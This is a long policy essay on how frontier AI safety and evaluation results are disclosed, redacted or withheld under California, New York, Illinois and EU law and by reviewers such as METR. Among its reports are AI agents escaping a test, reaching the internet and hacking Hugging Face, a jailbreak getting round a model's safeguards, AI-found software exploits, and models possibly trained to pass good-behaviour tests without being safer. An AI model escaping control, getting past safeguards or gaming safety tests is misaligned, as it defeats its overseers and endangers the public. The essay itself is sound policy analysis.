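California and the European Union already require AI developers to disclose what they learn about their models' most serious risks, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. The state laws make developers publish summaries of their risk evaluation results, but let them redact the summaries and keep the originals. The government may therefore know no more about a redacted result than the public does. In the EU, developers send the full results to a regulator, and the public sometimes gets a shorter version.

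### The 2024 Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these plans. They could hold back details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but agreed that they should still share these with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

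The commitments were voluntary, and the companies kept them unevenly. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, but METR counted only 12 with published safety policies. That month, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model's safety results.

California lawmakers decided that voluntary publication was not enough. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had made publishing a framework standard practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

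### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

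Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

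Because the law requires summaries, developers have wide discretion over what to publish. Suppose a model completes 10 of 40 simulated break-ins to computer networks, and its developer set the danger threshold at 20. The developer could publish the score, the threshold and a description of the tasks. It could probably also comply by stating that it tested the model's hacking ability and found it below the threshold. Readers of the second version would not know how close the model came to the threshold, even though the developer redacted nothing.

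Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, because the duty begins when they make a model available to others. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

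Earlier versions of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. The list also includes removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state constitution requires the Legislature to give a reason for the secrecy, and its stated reason is that these reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That may well be true, but the law could have addressed the same concern by letting developers redact published assessments, as it already does for released models.

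Internal models matter because they are often a developer's most capable ones. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that they sometimes run with fewer safeguards than public products. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models.

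OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, but SB 53 may not have required even a confidential report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An escape that injures nobody would probably count only if it involved this kind of deception. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

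### Redaction without a regulator's copy

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must describe in the published version what kind of information they removed and why, unless the description would reveal too much, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

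The Seoul signatories agreed to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society of disclosure. SB 53 has no such test, so a developer can withhold a trade secret however useful it would be to the public.

No state official has to approve a redaction, and none automatically receives the unredacted version. The attorney general, who enforces the law, might obtain it in a lawsuit but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. If a frontier developer removes a score from its transparency report, the score may therefore stay inside the company. In fund regulation, by contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission receives every figure that it withholds from the public.

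SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they did so reasonably and in good faith. A summary that described a model as safe when the redacted pages showed the opposite would probably break this rule. Someone would have to discover the violation, though, and employees are best placed to do so. The law protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report to the attorney general or federal authorities that the developer has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger.

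SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and these employees' reports from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to obtain them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and governor an annual report on incidents that contains only anonymous, aggregated information. The office and the attorney general may share individual incident and employee reports with other state agencies or the federal government, but the law does not expressly permit them to share the internal-use summaries in the same way.

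### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed in kind from California's law but ended up similar to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The original text of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and keep the unredacted version. Both authorities could also request a copy with redactions only where federal law required them. The amended law has no such provision. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) instead follows SB 53 almost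 word for word on transparency reports, the grounds for redaction and the five years for which developers must keep the unredacted information. It differs slightly in requiring the safety framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail".

The rules on confidential reports, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), depart further from California's.

| | California | New York |
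|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can change the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer | The developer, if the state agrees |
| May the state share those summaries with other authorities? | The law doesn't expressly say so | Yes |
| First annual report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its freedom-of-information law, including copies it sends to other government bodies. Narayan proposes that states share these reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would let more officials see them without making them public. Similarly, federal bank regulators now propose to let banks share examination findings more widely.

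New York's RAISE Act creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks and will run its own evaluations of advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that developers must file their internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

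The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) also requires DIGIT to publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it. The list will make the annual incident reports harder to keep anonymous. If the list includes only six companies and a report describes one incident with a video-generating model, readers may be able to guess whose model it was.

New York's DIGIT can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident, under a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). DIGIT could use this power to ask for redacted material without new legislation, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

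### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check that they have complied with the law and that their internal controls work (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and explain any deviation from the law's requirements.

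Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The accepted grounds for redaction are trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill.

Lawyers disagree about whether Illinois will see the full report or only a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the attorney general and the emergency management agency will receive the redacted copy, while the developer keeps the original for as long as the model is in use plus five years. McDermott describes the same arrangement. But National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* tells companies that the state will get the full report.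 The first reading is more likely, because requiring developers to keep the original for years would matter less if the state already had a copy.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois adds an auditor, who can hardly judge whether a developer followed its framework without seeing unredacted records. But the audit is about compliance, so it could confirm that a company ran its tests for biological weapons risk as promised without revealing the model's scores to the public.

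### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

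The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, but not the results of their risk evaluations. The rules on those results are in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 as one way to comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

A company that has signed the safety chapter must write a Model Report for the AI Office before it puts a model on the EU market. The report sets out the company's evaluation results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes samples of the model's outputs from the tests, so that officials can interpret the scores for themselves. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it.

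The public gets a much shorter version, if it gets one at all. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 requires a summary for a model also available in California, so Europeans may learn more from the Californian document than from the European one.

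Article 78 of the Act obliges officials, and anyone else who helps to apply it, to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security, among other interests. The EU's general law on access to documents still applies to the Commission. It can refuse a request in order to protect a company's commercial interests, but must consider whether an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It doesn't have to consider this if disclosure would harm public security. A journalist who asked for a Model Report would probably be refused, but could argue that the public interest justifies disclosure. The exemptions in California and New York rule out that argument.

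The European system resembles bank supervision, in which officials see nearly everything and the public sees what the officials or the bank can safely release. Its main gap is internal use, because the EU's AI Act generally applies to models that a company puts on the market. A company may not have to report on a model it uses only internally.

### How government testers publish their results

Governments also test models, and no statute specifies what the two best-known testers must publish. The UK's AI Security Institute usually doesn't name the models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and gave mostly trends and averages, such as a rise in models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Policymakers can use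 such results to track how fast the danger is growing, but they don't help a company work out which of two models is safer.

The institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on developers to let it test them before release. A developer that expected bad publicity might stop cooperating. The institute does name models in some cases. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart published results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts.

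The most detailed criticism published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, concerns Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It later published reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The centre said in May 2026 that it had carried out more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some on unreleased models, but it has published few of the results.

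Access explains only part of the difference. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, whereas CAISI sees unreleased American models under agreements that protect the developers' secrets. But CAISI can also test American models after their release, as it did for the DeepSeek report, which named OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 as comparisons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for political bias and censorship, and to publish the findings where appropriate. The plan contained no similar instruction to publish criticism of American models.

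Selective publication makes CAISI's reports less useful as a guide to risk. Readers can see how a Chinese model compares with the American models CAISI chose, but not whether another American model did badly in a confidential test.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Federal oversight has so far relied mainly on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. By December the vetting looked less voluntary. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

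As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest publication duty. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the version introduced in July would have required developers to publish information about their frontier models, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. That version was part of a package that would also have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals, so the states' publication duties would remain in force. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and has lost its formal Republican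 co-leader, Representative Jay Obernolte.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval, based on tests by independent organisations, before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

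Under the MONITOR Act, people could infer from a model's release that it had passed, even if the test results stayed secret, just as bank customers in 1933 could infer that officials considered a reopened bank sound. A long delay in approval would suggest a problem, though the regulator might also be short of staff. Outsiders could infer less from the SAFE AI Act's checks on internal models, because they might not know that those models existed.

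Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which had not been formally introduced when Politico published it in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A contested case might make some test results public, although a judge could seal the evidence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After critics objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Whether developers still have to publish the reports that California and New York require could depend on the final wording.

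### Is public misreading a reason for secrecy?

The two states' laws, the EU's Act and Code, and the Seoul commitments do not list the risk that the public will misread a result as a reason to withhold it. McDermott's list of the grounds for redaction in Illinois does not include it either. The texts allow withholding to protect trade secrets, security, safety and investigations. A developer that feared people would mistake a score of 25% on a hacking test for a 25% chance of a cyberattack could add an explanation, but could not lawfully redact the score for that reason alone.

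In fund and insurance regulation, by contrast, officials have openly defended secrecy on the grounds that readers would misinterpret the information. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI laws had a different purpose. California's findings state that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do, and SB 53 relies more on transparency than on safety standards. The ban on misleading statements also treats possible confusion as a reason to describe risks accurately rather than withhold them.

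The states require only summaries of results, and the EU's Code calls only for high-level descriptions. A developer that worries a number will confuse readers can therefore leave it out without citing a ground for redaction or disclosing that the number exists.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; summary of results for each released model | Same | Training data summary; summaries of the framework and Model Report if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
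| Sent only to the authority | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Same | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports |
| Grounds for removing material from the public version | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Who receives the unredacted version | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Same | The AI Office, apart from redactions that national security law requires |
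| Freedom of information | Confidential reports are exempt | Same, including copies sent to other authorities | Access law applies, with exceptions |
| Public misreading as a ground for secrecy | No | No | No |

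## Why are AI evaluation results withheld from the public?

The laws in California, New York and the EU let developers withhold parts of their safety reports from the public, but each developer decides how much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers may also worry that a result will expose them to lawsuits or that readers will misunderstand it, though they have less to gain from saying so.

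### The score and the supporting detail

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general case for keeping some true information secret. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or just the general idea that something can be done. He also describes "attention hazards", in which drawing attention to facts that are already public makes them more dangerous. For example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 letter that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

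The questions and correct answers in a biology evaluation could be hazardous data. The overall score is at most an attention hazard, because a would-be attacker learns from it only that the model is worth trying. If the model is on sale, the attacker could find that out by using it. Health officials and the model's business customers can also use the score as a warning. The risk of misuse is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold the answers than to withhold the score. An exception is a score that shows which kinds of dangerous request a model's safeguards handle worst.

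Competitors also learn more from the details than from the result. A company that reads that a rival's model completed 10 of 40 simulated break-ins knows roughly how far behind it is, but not how to catch up. It might learn how from a description of the training method. Even the result alone can help a little, since a company may invest more in an approach once it knows that someone else has made it work.

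Developers also remove details from evaluation results to protect trade secrets, and these are often the same details they would remove for public safety. If a rival copies a method and takes some of the developer's customers, the developer loses money but the public may gain. The public may also lose if the rival uses the method to build dangerous models sooner. A developer can sincerely cite public safety for a redaction that also protects its profits, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more.

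Developers may withhold a score because it could be used against them in court. Suppose a developer releases a model that did well on a hacking test, and criminals then use the model to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers could cite the score as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. This is a poor reason for secrecy, because the public has an interest in companies answering for risks they knew about. The legal risk can also discourage a company from running a test or writing down an awkward result.

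The fear that readers will misinterpret results, which is prominent in fund and insurance regulation, applies mainly to the score. Supporting detail usually helps readers interpret a score, so a developer worried about misunderstanding should publish more detail.

| Reason | The score | The supporting detail |
|---|---|---|
| It could help someone cause harm | Rarely | Often, especially test answers and working attacks |
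| It could help competitors build faster | A little | Often, especially training methods |
| It contains trade secrets | Rarely | Often |
| It could be used in a lawsuit | Yes | Yes |
| Readers could misunderstand it | Yes | Rarely |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit that publishes the time-horizon chart, examine how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Faster research would leave companies and governments less time to prepare for each new danger. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

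METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

This estimate was based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

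METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. If progress doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit.

The public could not have reached METR's figure from released models alone. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, the document describing that model's tests and safeguards, had reported a 1.7-times speed-up. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone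 who saw only the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

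METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. This limitation is serious here because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, and other experts might have read it differently.

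The redactions made METR's forecast harder to check than its measurement. Readers can see how the internal models changed the estimated speed-up. But METR also reported that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for checking that conclusion. It is one of the judgements that most needs checking, because METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in where it ended up.

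By contrast, METR was able to publish a figure that readers could easily misunderstand. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR explained that this was very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

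Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and so increase the risks that concerned METR. McCandlish also said the information was commercially sensitive.

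The roadmap argument is plausible for evidence about what caused the speed-up, such as a new way of using AI in training, but weaker for evidence about its size. The redactions also limited how much detail METR could give in its estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Some of those estimates might have revealed a method, but readers cannot know how many.

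### The public and private August reports

METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2.

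METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was literally consistent with that number, but its "not yet" suggests a clear gap between 1.97 and 2, which are practically the same when the measurement is this uncertain. METR thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL.

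In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

The usual reasons for secrecy don't explain the wording. "Roughly 2" would have been harder to misread than "not yet by a factor of 2" and no more useful to competitors.

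### What Anthropic told investors

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. In the amended filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. It said it had done so because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

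The August report covered earlier models, so the filing does not necessarily contradict it. But the filing gave the public a clear statement about a threshold, while the August report had left readers with the impression that the speed-up was still below 2.

US securities law gives companies a strong reason to make such statements. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if an S-1 misstates a material fact. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

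Crossing a safety threshold could matter to investors because it might delay a profitable model or require expensive security. Suppose a company warns that its business could suffer if its models cross such a threshold, when it already knows that they have. The warning is true, but it misleads investors by implying that this hasn't happened yet. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, proceed on similar grounds. Alphabet had referred investors to its earlier warnings about possible privacy and security problems without telling them about a serious flaw it had already found.

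Securities law is stricter than California's AI law, which has exceptions for trade secrets and good-faith mistakes. The SEC lets companies remove confidential terms from contracts attached to an S-1 only if those terms are not material. A company therefore cannot omit a material fact just because its competitors would like to know it.

Securities law does not fully explain why Anthropic disclosed the threshold. On the day METR published its findings, McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood against its safety policy. The law also protects investors rather than the public. It may force a company to disclose that it has crossed a threshold, but not the test results behind that judgement unless they are material too. A danger that would fall mostly on other people might not seem important to someone deciding whether to buy the shares.

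### Biological and cyber results

Developers' reports on biological and cyber risks usually give a rating and some overall scores but leave out the tasks and the model's answers. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in the system card that this was a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

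In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found large numbers of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company described a few that developers had already fixed but withheld most of the rest, because publishing a flaw before users can install a fix would help attackers.

For some of the flaws it withheld, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once the company releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, attackers can't learn anything useful from the hash. Publishing it prevents the company from inventing or improving the evidence later, but doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

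The biological section of the Mythos system card summarised a trial in which biologists wrote laboratory plans with the model's help. Anthropic gave the average number of critical errors but did not publish the plans. Outsiders can compare that average with the results for earlier models, but they have to trust the experts who marked the plans. Delaying publication is less useful in biology than in software security, because a software flaw becomes much less dangerous after users install a fix, whereas a laboratory method can stay dangerous for decades.

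Developers can also publish their own failures. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". A company has a good reason to keep such a gap secret while attackers could still use it, but once they no longer can, secrecy would mainly protect the company's reputation.

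In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. But his praise depended on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

### What secrecy costs

Readers need more than scores when experts disagree about what the scores mean. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers know too little about the risk of losing control of AI to rely on private judgements. Cotra explains that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests without making the models safer.

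An accountant can check a company's profits in private because accounting standards define what counts as profit. AI safety has no comparable standards, so Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers' claims is premature, and that researchers cannot develop good standards without seeing the evidence.

This objection is strongest for evidence that experts could reasonably interpret differently, such as the material on Anthropic's research speed. It is weaker for the code of a working cyberattack, because outside researchers can discuss how dangerous a model is without it.

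Secrecy also lets developers judge the safety of their own models. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also chooses the tests, summarises the results and decides what to redact. Even honest staff may prefer the more reassuring of two accurate sentences. Voters and legislators then have to judge proposals to slow AI development or leave it alone using evidence selected by companies that would gain or lose billions of dollars from the decision.

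Publishing everything would not solve this problem either if it helped reckless developers build more dangerous models faster. Bostrom's argument and Cotra's conflict most when the same document shows both how large a risk is and how to increase it.

### Can an outside reviewer check the redactions?

A compromise is for an outsider to read the full report and tell the public whether the redactions are misleading. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. In its first such review, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR again read an unredacted version for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the reasons for five redactions.

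Checking redactions is not enough if a company leaves evidence out of the report altogether. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had no specific redactions to assess. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Its review of the August report was more useful here because it compared Anthropic's public wording with the private version and other internal data.

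Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. In October 2026 it announced that six METR employees would have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

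The company's three levels of access come with different rights to publish.

| Level | Access | What the reviewer may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings, with redactions that it may publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, has much weaker rights in its review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has the best reasons for secrecy in that area, but the public also depends most on the reviewer there because so little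 of the evidence is public. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

Anthropic does not pay METR for its assessments. METR says on its website that donations fund its work, though AI companies have given it free access to models and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. METR's *Updates* list funding commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. METR therefore depends less on Anthropic's money than an ordinary auditor does on its client's fees, but it still depends on the company for access.

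In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

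These are serious weaknesses. The comparison with bank supervisors by Anthropic's chief executive makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot tell its supervisors to leave. But METR published an unwelcome finding about the August report while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so its ties to the company do not always stop it from publishing such findings.

Fear of losing access can make a reviewer's approval less reliable without making its criticism less reliable. Suppose 20 of every 100 safety reports are misleading, and a good reviewer criticises 16 of those 20 and no honest reports. It approves the other 84, of which four, or about 5%, are misleading. If fear of losing access makes it criticise only eight misleading reports, it approves 92, of which 12, or about 13%, are misleading. Every report it criticises is still misleading. Readers therefore have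 more reason to believe METR when it says that Anthropic understated the acceleration than when it finds a set of redactions justified.

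## Can outsiders reproduce withheld AI evaluation results?

Outsiders who doubt a developer's account of its model can sometimes check it themselves. They can pay to use the model, download its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the developer has released them, or make calculations from what the developer has published about its training.

| What is available | What outsiders can measure | What they miss |
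|---|---|---|
| Paid access | The released product's test scores, refusals, cheating and speed | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | All of that, plus how well the model predicts text and what it does once someone removes its safeguards | The developer's stronger, unreleased models |
| Published training data and figures | Whether test questions were in the training data, how much computing power the developer used, how fast its models are improving | Whether the figures are accurate |

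Paid access is enough to reproduce many general scores. Epoch AI scores released models on its capabilities index and gives OpenAI's o3 147.1, with a confidence interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic's version of the index gives o3 149. The two-point gap is small, given that the two versions may not combine the same tests. Response times can also offer clues about a model's design, and Epoch AI has measured how long GPT-5.6 and Claude models take to begin answering as prompts get longer.

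Downloadable weights let outsiders run tests that a developer might block on its own servers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a downloadable model. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The attacks cost about $1,000 per version.

### Calculating from OpenAI's loss figures

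Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:
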